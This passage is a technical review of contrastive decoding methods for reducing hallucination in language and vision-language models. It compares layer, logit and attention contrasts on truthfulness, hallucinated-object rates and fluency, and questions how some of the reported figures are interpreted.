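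A program can also decide at each token whether to contrast at all. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) does this for contrasts between layers. Its method raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by more than 10% on most of the models tested, while contrasting layers at every token sometimes scored below greedy decoding. This product can rise even when answers become less truthful. In a DoLa result that Huang cites, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, while the share that were truthful fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because the model declined to answer much less often.

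Chen and colleagues subtract attention weights instead of logits. In each layer, these weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier word and each part of the image. The method computes them for the clean and the noisy image, multiplies the clean weights by 1 + alpha, and subtracts alpha times the noisy weights wherever noise increased the weight. Later layers process the result as usual, and the method needs no cut-off.

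On LLaVA, BLEU-4 returned to 0.096 and GPT-5's rating rose to 0.980. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object was 51.0%, compared with 51.8% for the logit contrast and 54.1% for ordinary sampling. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, that share was 20.8%, compared with 22.6% and 23.2%. The malformed outputs also disappeared.

Fluency clearly improves, but hallucination falls only slightly. Chen and colleagues also split the pictures by whether an ordinary description had mentioned an absent object. Among pictures where it had not, 8.2% of the objects mentioned under the logit contrast were absent, compared with 4.5% under the attention contrast. They blame the logit contrast for the 8.2%, but some of it is surely chance, since a second ordinary description sampled for the same pictures would also contain errors. They don't report how many. Among pictures where the model had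 already hallucinated, the two methods were nearly equal, at 23.0% and 22.6%.

With greedy decoding, they got 51.6% by contrasting logits and 50.5% by contrasting attention, but they don't report a figure for greedy decoding alone. Bendre and colleagues measured 50.0% for greedy decoding alone with the same model, on a different set of pictures.
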